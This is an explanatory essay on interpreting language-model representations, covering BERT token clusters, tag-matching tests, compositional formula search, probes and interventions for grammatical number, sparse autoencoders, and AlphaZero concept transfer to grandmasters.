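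Most of these combinations stay within one broad word class, at least in the single-language models. No coarse part of speech contains more than six fine tags, so every cluster that matches a coarse tag should also be counted in the table. In cased BERT, 42% of clusters match a coarse tag, out of the 47% counted in the table. In XLM-R the figures are 47% and 70%, so about a third of the clusters that its tags describe cross the boundaries between nouns, verbs and other classes, perhaps because so many of them consist of words that share a fragment.

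### How often a random cluster would pass

Allowing a cluster to match a combination of more tags makes the test easier to pass, as merging tags does. Whether such a match is informative therefore depends on how many tags a random cluster would need to pass.

Suppose that in a hypothetical dataset, 40% of the tokens are singular nouns, 25% are proper nouns, 15% are adjectives, 10% are plural nouns and 10% have other tags. In an average random cluster, the most common tag covers 40% of the tokens, the top two cover 65%, the top three cover 80% and the top four cover 90%. If four tags are allowed, more than half of random clusters pass, even though nothing connects their members.

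When three tags are allowed, chance matches are again mainly a problem for small clusters. More than a third of random ten-token clusters would have 90% of their members in the three most common categories, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 random 210-token clusters. A table that reports only the number of tags does not distinguish small clusters from large ones.

Which tags are in the union also matters. Suppose that past forms, gerunds and third-person forms together make up 6% of the data, while singular nouns, proper nouns and adjectives make up 80%. A random cluster of reasonable size would almost never be 90% verbs of those three kinds, so finding such a cluster is strong evidence that something about verbs holds it together. The second union also has three tags, but it describes a typical cluster almost as well as an unusual one. Similarly, nouns are common in news text, so Dalvi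 and colleagues' cluster of singular and plural nouns is distinctive because its words are for food and plants.

Sajjad and colleagues do not compare their table with random groups of the same sizes, so the 38% and 65% are upper limits on the share of clusters that a union of up to three tags meaningfully explains.

### Searching for a logical formula

Counting tags can find unions within one tag set, but finding a combination such as "(past OR gerund) AND thinking" requires a search over logical formulas. The standard method comes from Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. They developed it to describe single neurons, each of which produces one number in a network's internal vectors. They treated a neuron as the set of inputs on which it is strongly active and searched for a formula that picks out the same set. A cluster is also a set of inputs, so the method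 applies directly to clusters.

A formula joins listed categories with AND, OR and NOT. Its score is the intersection over union, or IoU. If C is the set of tokens in the cluster and F the set of tokens that satisfy the formula, then

IoU = |C ∩ F| / |C ∪ F|

The score is 1 if the formula covers exactly the tokens in the cluster and 0 if it covers none of them. Unlike the 90% rule, the score also falls when the formula covers many tokens outside the cluster.

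Take the cluster of 55 past forms, 30 gerunds and 15 third-person forms again. Suppose that the whole dataset contains 150 past forms, 60 gerunds and 40 third-person forms, and that 110 of these 250 verbs concern thinking, including 95 of the 100 in the cluster. The formulas then score as follows:

| Formula | Share of the cluster covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| past | 55% | 55/195 = 0.28 |
| past OR gerund | 85% | 85/225 = 0.38 |
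| past OR gerund OR third person | 100% | 100/250 = 0.40 |
| (past OR gerund OR third person) AND thinking | 95% | 95/115 = 0.83 |

The third formula satisfies the 90% rule, so the rule gives no reason to continue. Adding "AND thinking" lowers the coverage slightly but doubles the IoU, because it excludes most of the verbs that lie in other clusters.

Trying every formula quickly becomes impossible as formulas get longer. With three ways to attach a new category (AND, OR, AND NOT), the number of formulas with exactly k categories is 3^(k−1) × n × (n−1) × … × (n−k+1), where n is the length of the list. The part-of-speech, semantic, chunking and CCG tags total 1,415 categories, so there are about 25 billion formulas of length three. Mu and Andreas instead used beam search, which scores all single categories and keeps the best ten. It then extends each of these with every category on the list,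 keeps the ten best results, and repeats until it reaches the maximum length.

They first applied the method to an image classifier, with categories such as colours, objects and scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with a single category to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. One neuron's best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of about 0.05. A ten-part formula that added pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields and excluded football fields raised this to 0.17, which suggests that the neuron responds to sports grounds in general. These scores are still low. An IoU of 0.17 means that the areas where the neuron is active and the areas that match the formula overlap in only 17% of their combined area.

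Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 88 of them (69%) responded to a meaningful combination, while the other 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88, 50 had formulas whose parts were obviously related, such as types of tower, and ten were specialisations such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". One of the remaining 28 had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and its images all show vertical rails. The dataset had no category for vertical rails, so the search combined objects that have them. A researcher who reads only the formula could therefore mistake a single unlisted category for an arbitrary mixture.

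Allowing longer formulas takes more computing time and also makes scores harder to interpret. The search can always keep a shorter formula if an extension does not help, so the best score on the data never falls as the maximum length increases. In a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, scores were still rising beyond 30 categories. Even a high score may not show what a neuron does. One neuron in that model had an IoU of 0.586, more than twice that of the other examples shown with it, for a formula whose main condition was that the first sentence contains a singular or plural noun, but Mu and Andreas call the neuron's function unclear. Most sentences contain a noun, so a formula of this kind, like a common tag, probably overlaps with any neuron that is active on most inputs.

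### Better searches, and a check on their results

Beam search can discard the beginning of the best formula at an early step and cannot go back. *Towards a Fuller Understanding of Neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) estimates the possible scores to avoid many exact calculations, and proves that the search still finds the best formula inside the beam, though not necessarily the best overall. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) still describes exhaustive search as infeasible in most of the usual settings.

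*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduced the first search guaranteed to find the best-scoring formula among all those up to the chosen length. For each partial formula, the algorithm calculates the highest and lowest IoU that any extension could reach. It drops a partial formula and all its extensions if their highest possible score is below the lowest possible score for another partial formula's extensions. It explores the most promising formulas first and stops when no remaining formula could beat the best one found.

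On image data with overlapping categories, this showed that beam search had missed the best explanation for 9% of neurons in one network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. Usually the better formula used different categories, often joined by AND or AND NOT. Sometimes only the grouping changed. For one neuron, beam search had found "(table OR sink) AND white", with an IoU of 0.036, while the best formula was "(white AND table) OR sink", with an IoU of 0.040. The formulas differ in meaning, since only the first requires the sink to be white. The gains in score were small. Where the two searches disagreed, the average rose from 0.073 to 0.077 in the first network and by even less in the others. Beam search is thus a reasonable way to estimate how well a formula can fit a neuron, but the exact formula it returns is less reliable.

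With 1,198 overlapping categories, the optimal search needed about 96 minutes per neuron to guarantee the best formula, roughly as long as the original beam search, while improved beam searches took about two minutes. The optimal search slows down further when no formula fits well, because it can rule out few candidates. It is also slow when most items belong to several categories at once, as in language data, where every word has a part of speech, a semantic tag and often a capital letter or suffix. La Rosa and Gilpin tested only image networks and left transformers, such as BERT and its successors, to future work.

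An optimal formula is only the best fit to the data used in the search, so it needs a check on new data. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives a reason not to replace this check with a judgement of how plausible the formula seems. The study examined the "meet" of pairs of SAE latents, which is roughly the part that the two have in common. A language model judged whether each meet captured what the two latents share. It answered yes for 38% of the meets that predicted held-out tokens well and for 37% of the others, so its judgement did not help identify the good ones. In seven of 37 cases, the language model found nothing in common between two latents whose intersection was a clean concept. For a cluster, a researcher could search for a formula on half of the sentences and report its IoU on the other half.

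A formula that passes such a check describes which tokens are in the cluster, but the model need not compute membership by combining those categories. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether SAE latents combine as a simple union. If they did, "shovel" in "yellow shovel" would keep all the latents it has in "shovel" alone and perhaps gain some for "yellow". Sufficiently wide SAEs came close to this in artificial data built from known directions, but in a real model, adding a compatible adjective also switched off latents that had been active on the noun.

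### Number inside a mixed cluster

A model may still represent grammatical number when a cluster mixes singular and plural nouns. A small but consistent difference between "apple" and "apples" can remain inside the cluster, as it did between the two verb forms in the five-word example.

Number is also easy to confuse with agreement. Number is a property of a single word, so "keys" is plural in any sentence, while agreement is a relation between words, such as a subject and its verb. In "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies", "goes" must agree with "boy", not the nearer noun "keys". A model could mark every noun correctly as singular or plural and still predict a verb that agrees with the wrong noun. A cluster of nouns doesn't show whether a model makes this error, because it contains no information about which noun is the subject of which verb.

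A probe can test whether a mixed cluster encodes number, and an intervention can test whether the model uses that information. The probe is a simple classifier trained to distinguish singular from plural using only representations from inside the cluster. If it succeeds on words it was not trained on, the cluster encodes number. The researcher then removes or reverses that information on the subject noun and measures whether the model's prediction for the verb changes. If the probability of "go" rises relative to "goes" when the subject is singular, the model was using the information for agreement.

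Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, developed this procedure for BERT, using all nouns rather than those in one cluster. Their probe gives each representation r a score based on θ · r, where θ is a direction that it has learned. To erase what the probe found, they subtract the part of r that lies along θ:

r′ = r − (θ · r / ‖θ‖²) θ

Suppose that in two dimensions θ is (1, 1), "apple" is at (2, 1) and "apples" is at (0, −1). The products θ · r are 3 and −1, so the probe can distinguish the words. After the subtraction, both words are at (0.5, −0.5), where the product is 0. In a space with 768 dimensions, other directions may still encode grammatical number, so the researchers train a new probe on the result and repeat the process until no such probe succeeds.

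Lasri and colleagues could decode grammatical number (singular or plural) almost perfectly from nouns and verbs in every layer of BERT. Removing this information made BERT worse at choosing the verb form, which shows that BERT uses a simple linear encoding of number to make that choice. The encoding differs between nouns and verbs, so a researcher who studies a noun cluster has to train the probe on nouns. They also found that number information passes from the noun to the verb's position between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words in the sentence.

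This timing matters for Dalvi and colleagues' annotated clusters, which come from BERT's last layer. BERT predicts a hidden word from the last-layer representation at that word's own position, so changing a noun's representation in that layer cannot affect the predicted verb, however the model uses number. To test the food and plant cluster, researchers would have to change the representations of its nouns in an earlier layer, before the transfer is complete.

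Another safeguard is to use one probe to guide the intervention and a separate one to check it, because the intervention may change one probe's predictions without changing the information that the model uses. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) fits the intervention on one part of its data, trains the checking probe on a second and runs the final test on a third.

### Number, agreement and tense in later models

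Recent studies have found similar mechanisms in models that predict the next word. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small six-layer model. They found latents for plural nouns, for plural subjects and for producing a plural verb. When they removed the plural latents from a subject such as "men" in "the men in the park", the model switched to singular verbs. They measured 367 pairs of verb forms so that they wouldn't mistake a preference for "is" over "are" for a general effect.

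Lowering a plural latent made verbs singular more effectively than raising it made them plural, and latents for singular nouns had a weaker effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks the plural and represents the singular largely by the absence of that mark. They report similar results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. If so, a researcher looking for clusters would be wrong to expect two matching groups, one singular and one plural. One of the latents they found responded specifically to plural nouns for people, such as "children", so latents, too, can combine grammar and meaning.

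Some latents distinguished singular from plural nouns but had no effect on the verb, so the model encodes more about number than it uses for agreement. Another latent strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers artificially increased its activation. In ordinary sentences with a clause between subject and verb, however, it followed the number of the noun inside the clause instead of the subject's. An intervention can show that a component is able to change the verb even though the model does not normally use it for subject-verb agreement in such sentences, so the researchers also checked how each latent behaves in unaltered sentences.

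The code appears to be simpler when the model is about to produce the verb. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, examined six models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. In each, a single direction in a late layer controlled subject-verb agreement. Schiffman scored the models by how often a prompt with a plural subject led to a stronger preference for plural verbs than one with a singular subject, so 0.5 is chance. Keeping only this direction left the score at 0.91 or higher. Removing it lowered the score to 0.25 or less, and reversing it, to 0.10 or less. After the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the direction reduced the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

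Schiffman used only "is", "are", "was" and "were" to find the direction, but changing it while a model wrote longer text also disturbed other verbs, producing phrases such as "artificial intelligence have". The direction is therefore more likely to be a general code for number than a rule about those four words. This result is compatible with the several noun latents in Pythia and the separate noun and verb codes in BERT. Schiffman measured the last word of the prompt, where the model has already combined the available evidence about the subject, while the other two studies also looked at the nouns themselves. Nouns may still form several clusters at that earlier stage, even if the model represents number along a single direction just before the verb.

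Also, not every language has grammatical number. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) extends interventions to fifteen languages and three constructions, including subject–verb agreement, but leaves Chinese out of the agreement test because it has no grammatical number. In a multilingual model, a cluster that does not separate singular from plural may contain words from languages that do not mark the difference.

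Researchers can test the cluster of verb forms for tense in a similar way. They would train a probe to separate past forms from gerunds within the cluster, then change the tense in the model's representations and record what the model writes next. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) uses both methods to study tense and aspect, which marks whether an action is complete or in progress. It represents past, present and future as separate directions and shifts the model's representations along them while the model writes whole sentences. Whole sentences are the appropriate test because tense, unlike number, rarely determines the form of one particular later word. It affects the other verbs and time expressions in a passage, which a measurement of only the next word could miss.

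## Coherent clusters that no existing category describes

A person can easily describe the cluster of compound words in BERT's last layer, but Dalvi and colleagues had no category for it because none of their tag sets records how a word is built. The Penn Treebank tags words by grammatical role, so "bookshop" has the same tag as "shop". The semantic tags, WordNet and LIWC sort words mainly by meaning, and a compound can mean almost anything. The surface categories group words by form, using capitals and shared letter sequences, but "bookshop" and "raincoat" have no such sequence in common.

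Linguists have long had a name for compounds, so this cluster shows only that the researchers' list was incomplete. Other clusters match categories that people recognise at once but would probably not have thought to list. Some researchers argue that models also have concepts for which people have no word, which is a much stronger claim and needs different evidence.

### Distinctions that the tag sets do not make

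The same figure can appear in either of BERT's two clusters of decimal numbers. For example, 9.6 is grouped with percentages in "9.6%" and with sums of money in "9.6 billion euros". Dalvi and colleagues describe this as a difference in meaning. However, their annotators also noted in the full label for the money cluster that its numbers follow a currency symbol or come before a word ending in "-illion". BERT could therefore separate the two clusters by their neighbouring words, without representing the concept of money.

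The paper also reports that BERT separates land, sea and flying animals, but its published labels support only the first two groups. The list has no label for flying animals, and bees are among the land animals. The land animal group also includes "Paw", "Jaws" and "Sumatran", which are not animals.

Another cluster combines words for female relatives, such as "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt", with words for jobs, such as "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also contains "housekeeping" from a sentence unrelated to women or homes, which praises welfare staff for uncovering a benefits error. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that BERT learned the association with women from its training text, and warn that a system relying on such groupings could be biased. None of the tag sets has a category for roles that people associate with women, so a researcher who checked only the listed categories would have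 missed this cluster.

### How annotators built new labels

The annotators started with an empty list of labels. They saw each cluster as a word cloud, in which more frequent words were larger, and judged whether it was meaningful, answering yes, no, or "don't know or can't judge". If they answered yes, they chose an existing label or added a new one, which became available in the next round. Each label runs from general to specific. The ice hockey label, for example, goes from "semantic" through "entertainment" and "sport" to "ice hockey", so researchers can also study all the sports clusters together.

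This produced 174 labels, although an appendix to the paper gives the total as 183. Of the 174, 152 concern meaning, 11 concern spelling, 10 concern word form or word class, and one concerns position in the sentence. Semantic labels are so common partly because the instructions told annotators to look for meaning first, then syntax, then anything else. Their large share is therefore not evidence that BERT's last layer groups words mainly by meaning. In the automatic comparison for the same layer, about three times as many clusters matched a part of speech as matched a semantic tag.

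The annotators' judgments of whether a cluster was meaningful had an average Fleiss's kappa of 0.61, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect agreement. Two independent annotators might agree less often than this suggests, because the researchers compared each annotator with the final, consolidated answer, which presumably drew on that annotator's own answer. The figure also does not measure agreement on the labels, and two people who agree that a cluster is meaningful can still describe it differently.

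For 187 clusters, the annotators also judged whether the cluster and its sibling in the merger tree would form a meaningful larger group. They said yes for 142 (76%). For example, a cluster of American rock bands and one of British rock bands combine into rock bands, and Alam and colleagues give the example of Hindu and Muslim names. A slightly smaller K would have merged some of these pairs, so the level of detail in the new labels depends partly on K. The 76% is hard to evaluate because a broad label can fit many pairs and the paper reports no judgements of randomly chosen pairs.

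### Several true descriptions of one cluster

One cluster consists of words such as "12-year-old", and the annotators gave it four labels: hyphenated, adjective, ending in "-year-old", and age. Typical members fit all four, so to find out which property defines the cluster, a researcher needs words that fit some of the labels but not others.

Feldhus and Kopf explain that tests of a description often compare examples that fit it with "distractors" that do not. To decide between rival descriptions, the most useful distractors are words on which the descriptions disagree. These four would work for the "-year-old" cluster:

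| Test word | Hyphenated | Adjective | About age | Ends in "-year-old" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "well-known" | yes | yes | no | no |
| "elderly" | no | yes | yes | no |
| "six-month-old" in "a six-month-old baby" | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "three-year-old" in "the three-year-old slept" | yes | no | yes | yes |

Suppose the last two words fall into the cluster and the first two do not. "Ends in '-year-old'" is then too narrow because it excludes "six-month-old", and "adjective" fails because the cluster includes a noun. "Hyphenated" and "about age" are each too broad, but "hyphenated and about age" fits all four results. A real test would need many words of each type, since a single word may fall into a cluster for reasons specific to that word.

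BERT has separate clusters for hyphenated adjectives about periods of time, hyphenated heights, and hyphenated words that begin with "anti" or "pro", so hyphenation alone cannot explain the "-year-old" cluster. Age alone cannot explain it either, because another cluster contains words about being young.

The same approach would help with the sea animals. The paper's examples include salmon, trout, crabs, herring, oysters and squid, which "seafood" describes just as well. "Dolphin" and "seal" would help decide between the two labels, because they are sea animals that English-language news seldom treats as food. The cluster of relatives and household jobs could be described as either "female roles" or "family and household roles". Words such as "actress" and "policewoman" fit only the first label, while "grandfather" and "butler" fit only the second. Dalvi and colleagues don't report such a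 test, so their conclusion about gender is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Extending a cluster to new words

To run these tests, a researcher has to determine which cluster a new word belongs to. Ward's method has no rule for this because it only groups the points in the original data. Dalvi and colleagues first assigned each new word to the cluster with the nearest mean, which worked poorly. To see how this rule can fail, suppose in two dimensions that cluster A is a long, thin band from (−10, 0) to (10, 0), with its mean at (0, 0), and cluster B is small and round, with its mean at (10, 4). A new word at (9, 0) lies inside the band, but it is 9 away from A's mean and only about 4.1 from B's, so the rule assigns it to B.

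The researchers had more success with logistic regression. This classifier learns a vector of weights w and a constant b for every cluster, and uses them to calculate the probability that a representation x belongs to cluster k:

p(k) = exp(wₖ · x + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the clusters, so the probabilities add up to 1. Both methods separate two clusters with a straight boundary (a flat one in higher dimensions). The nearest-mean rule puts it halfway between the two means, but logistic regression can place it wherever it best separates the training examples. In the example, logistic regression could use the horizontal line at height 2, which correctly leaves (9, 0) in A.

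Dalvi and colleagues trained the classifier on 90% of the annotated data and tested it on the rest. Its precision was 75%, so about one assignment in four was wrong. To reduce the errors, they accepted an assignment only when its probability was at least 0.97, which also discarded some correct ones. They then applied the classifier to two million other news sentences to create the BERT ConceptNet dataset, which contains 997,195 labelled word occurrences, an average of 5,731 for each of the 174 labels.

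The paper gives no precision at the 0.97 threshold, so the error rate of the finished dataset is unknown. The 75% may also be a poor guide to it, because the test words all came from annotated clusters, which made up only 279 of the 1,000. Many words in the new sentences probably belong to unannotated clusters, and only the threshold keeps them out of the dataset. The number of occurrences can also make a category look more varied than it is. The cluster of rugby team names has 223 occurrences but only nine different words.

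To demonstrate the dataset, the researchers looked for the smallest set of BERT's neurons that could identify a category. They needed 19 neurons for Muslim names and 74 for the semantic tag "person". The difference shows that fine categories can lead to more specialised neurons, though a narrow category may be easier to recognise than a broad one.

### New categories in models of programming code

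Programming code has no widely accepted list of semantic categories, so Sharma and colleagues created most of their own. Computer science students labelled 500 clusters by hand, using lists of tokens and examples of code. The researchers also had a language model write labels, a method with its own errors, and reduced 1,724 raw labels to 43 standard tags. The clusters include mathematical operations, such as "abs", "max" and "floor", and the keywords that define a function in different languages, such as "function" in JavaScript and "def" in Python.

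One of the 43 tags, "Unclear Behavioral Role", covers the 21 clusters whose role remained unclear. Such a tag is useful because otherwise every cluster would need a descriptive label, even if none fit.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether clusters help people understand a model's predictions. The model identified the programming language of a piece of code, and three annotators saw the token that most influenced its answer. The token alone explained the answer in 24.3% of cases, and the cluster helped in another 37.0%. For example, "<" can be a comparison or part of the marker that opens a block of PHP code, and the other tokens in its cluster can show which. The annotators also saw a language model's explanation of the cluster, so the improvement may not be due to the cluster alone.

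### Using SAEs to find concepts that nobody specified

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are especially good at finding concepts that researchers have not thought of. They wrote partly in response to disappointing results on concepts that researchers had specified in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers on 113 such concepts, for example whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE latents did no better than those that used the model's own representations. Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE only approximates a representation, so it loses some information.

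SAEs have done better when the researcher doesn't already know which concept to look for. A researcher who wants to know what makes people click on a headline can't test every possible property, but an SAE provides a manageable list of latents, and the researcher can select those that predict clicks. In a study by Movva and colleagues, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or prompting a language model, and people found the hypotheses more helpful. An unreliable latent also does less harm here, because once the researcher has put the concept into words, they can label the headlines directly and check the prediction without using the latent.

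Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean only that the researcher could not have named the right concept beforehand, so the concept may be a familiar one, such as surprise. Their argument therefore applies to categories such as compound words, but it doesn't show that models have concepts that are new to people. It also doesn't show whether SAEs find unlisted categories better than clustering does, because Peng and colleagues describe no comparison with clusters of token representations.

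### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and conclude that people need new words for machine concepts. One reason is that a familiar label encourages confirmation bias. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activation followed the sentiment of a text fairly well, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would add an M for "machine" to "sentiment", as a reminder that the neuron may differ from the human idea in ways nobody has yet examined.

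Hewitt and colleagues also argue that words are easier to combine than long descriptions. English speakers can form "houseboat" because they have a word for a house rather than just a description of one. They accept that existing language may be able to describe any concept, if necessary in a long paragraph, but say that such descriptions are too cumbersome for efficient communication. This is a reasonable defence of new words as a convenience, but the concession weakens the claim in the paper's title that people cannot understand AI without them.

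Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen for systems that surpass people, because those systems will rely on knowledge that people lack. This is a reason to doubt another objection, that the gap will close by itself as models become more capable.

In a proof of concept, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the vectors for those words, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. One word controls the length of the model's responses, another makes them more varied, and a third represents what the model treats as a good response. The first two convey human concepts to the model. Only the third is an attempt to convey a concept from the model to humans, which is what explaining an unexplained cluster requires.

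### What chess grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers more direct evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached a superhuman level by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can still be predicted from its internal activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players do not have.

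They represented each concept as a vector v in the network's internal space. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the continuation it preferred with worse ones that it rejected. They looked for a vector with few non-zero entries that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ is the network's internal vector for the position in the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ is the one for the position in the worse continuation. If AlphaZero was trying to avoid something, the inequality was reversed. The researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength disagreed on the best move, since these were more likely to involve advanced ideas.

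Most of the resulting vectors were not useful, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second filter kept a concept only if the researchers could reconstruct its vector more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. It removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original concepts. The second filter makes it more likely that a concept is new to people, but a sample of games cannot prove that no player has ever had the idea.

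The grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave then took part in a three-phase study, described in the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). Each player worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

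| Grandmaster | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, and the resulting weakness later made a queen sacrifice possible. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before training and two of four new ones afterwards. For another concept, prioritizing space over winning back material, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before training but missed it in another afterwards.

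Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which appears too low. If it measures the variation between concepts, it should be at least about 0.32, the smallest value possible for whole-number changes that fit these results. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of seven, so the evidence for an improvement would be weaker than the paper suggests.

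The study also doesn't describe a control group of grandmasters who trained on unrelated AlphaZero positions. The researchers did make this comparison for the earlier version of AlphaZero, which learned more from positions that illustrated the concept than from random ones. They acknowledge that the training may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for more counterintuitive moves, and they fairly describe the result as a proof of concept.

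### Whether a name explains anything

Calling a puzzling cluster "blick" does not explain it, and the name may give the impression that somebody understands it. Hewitt and colleagues concede that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it, but they argue that a name is a first step because it lets people discuss the concept and combine it with others while they work out what it means. They add that a new concept must be close enough to what people already know for them to learn it.

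The chess study suggests that examples may matter more than names for learning a concept. If the grandmasters did learn the concepts, they did so without labels, and Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear exactly what a concept's positions have in common. Researchers could try something similar with a cluster of words by showing people some of its members and asking them to find others in a mixed list. People who succeeded would have learned to recognise the pattern, even if they could not describe it.

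*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes an attempt to get an explanation from the model itself. After training a new word, the researchers asked the model open-ended questions about its meaning and had a second model, Gemini, summarise the answers. For a word that made the model give wrong answers, the summary correctly identified that effect, although not every question produced a useful reply. The researchers could check the summary because they had chosen the effect. For an unexplained cluster, nobody knows the right answer, so the model's description would need testing on new examples, like any other label.

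## Clusters in which people see no pattern, and what produces them

The three annotators found nothing meaningful in 36 (12.9%) of the 279 clusters they examined from BERT's last layer. Dalvi and colleagues drew the 279 at random from the layer's 1,000 clusters, so the whole layer probably has about 130 such clusters. Allowing for sampling error, the number could be from about 95 to 160.

The figure also allows a rough estimate of how many unaligned clusters are uninterpretable. In the companion study by Sajjad and colleagues, about 53% of this model's clusters matched no category, averaged over its layers. If that also holds for the last layer, and none of the uninterpretable clusters matched a category, then about a quarter of the unaligned clusters are uninterpretable and the rest are compositional or unlisted.

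### How firm the figure of 36 is

Besides "yes" and "no", the annotators could answer "don't know or can't judge". The guidelines recommended this answer for word groups that are "not understandable at all", which also fairly describes a meaningless cluster. The 243 meaningful clusters and the 36 others account for all 279, leaving none in a "can't judge" category. Perhaps no such answers remained after the annotators' disagreements were resolved, or perhaps the researchers counted them as "no", in which case the 36 may include clusters that the annotators lacked the information to judge.

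The agreement figures, which compare each annotator with the consolidated answer, leave further doubt about the 36 clusters judged meaningless. On average the two matched for 91.7% of clusters, so each annotator differed from the consolidated answer on about 23 of the 279. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, since two people who each said "yes" to a random 87% of clusters would agree 78% of the time. The 23 differences are also many compared with the 36 clusters. If half of an annotator's differences concerned those 36, that annotator considered only about two thirds of them meaningless.

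Two annotators who each disagree with the final answer on 23 clusters could disagree with each other on as many as 46, which would mean a kappa below 0.3 instead of the reported 0.61. They could also disagree on none, if the 23 clusters are the same for both. The published figures do not show how often the two disagreed with each other, which matters for any later comparison with their answers, such as ChatGPT's relabelling of these clusters.

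Dalvi and colleagues do not investigate why the 36 clusters looked meaningless. Several causes are possible, and more than one may apply to the same cluster.

### Words that fit nowhere

Ward's method puts every word in a cluster, even a word whose representation has no close neighbours. These strays tend to end up together because the merging cost increases with cluster size as well as distance. If two strays are 12 apart and each is 10 from the mean of a cluster of 200 words, the cost of adding one of them to the large cluster is (200 × 1)/(200 + 1) × 10², or about 99.5. The cost of merging the two strays is only ½ × 12² = 72, so the algorithm pairs them even though each is closer to the large cluster's mean. The pair can then take in more strays, and its members may have little in common except that they have no close neighbours.

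K-means also assigns every point to a cluster. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025) reports that k-means often forced items into clusters that did not fit them, and therefore uses an algorithm that can leave items out. To check whether a suspicious cluster consists of leftovers, a researcher can run this kind of algorithm on the original points and count how many of the cluster's members it excludes.

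### How density-based clustering leaves points out

For density-based clustering, which forms clusters only where points are crowded, the recent studies mostly use an algorithm called HDBSCAN. According to the documentation of the software library hdbscan, the algorithm begins by measuring how crowded each point's surroundings are. A point's core distance is the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the user chooses k. HDBSCAN then replaces the distance d between two points a and b with their mutual reachability distance:

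d′(a, b) = max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}

This moves isolated points further from everything else and has little effect in crowded regions. Suppose seven words lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30, and k is 2. The first six have core distances of 1 or 2. The word at 30 has a core distance of 19, because its second-nearest neighbour is at 11. Its distance to the nearest word therefore rises from 18 to 19, while the gap of 8 between the two groups stays the same.

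Next, the algorithm links all the points into a tree, using the shortest links possible, and then removes the links one by one, starting with the longest. Removing the link of length 19 cuts off a single word. If the user has set a minimum cluster size of three, the algorithm doesn't count that word as a cluster and records only that it has dropped out. Removing the link of length 8 leaves two groups of three words, and both qualify as clusters.

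HDBSCAN then has to choose between one large cluster and the two smaller ones inside it. It gives each cluster a stability score, which is the sum over its points of

1/(distance at which the point leaves) − 1/(distance at which the cluster appears)

The two groups appear at a distance of 8 and break up at 2, so each scores 3 × (½ − ⅛) = 1.125, for a total of 2.25. The large cluster scores about 0.80, so the algorithm keeps the two groups instead. HDBSCAN labels the word at 30 as noise, as it does every point outside the chosen clusters.

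*Clustering without clusters* (2026), a study of brain recordings, points out that HDBSCAN can also find no clusters. That is useful when points vary continuously instead of forming separate groups. Ward's method with K = 1,000 would cut even a perfectly smooth spread of points into 1,000 pieces, and a person could hardly say how one piece differs from the next.

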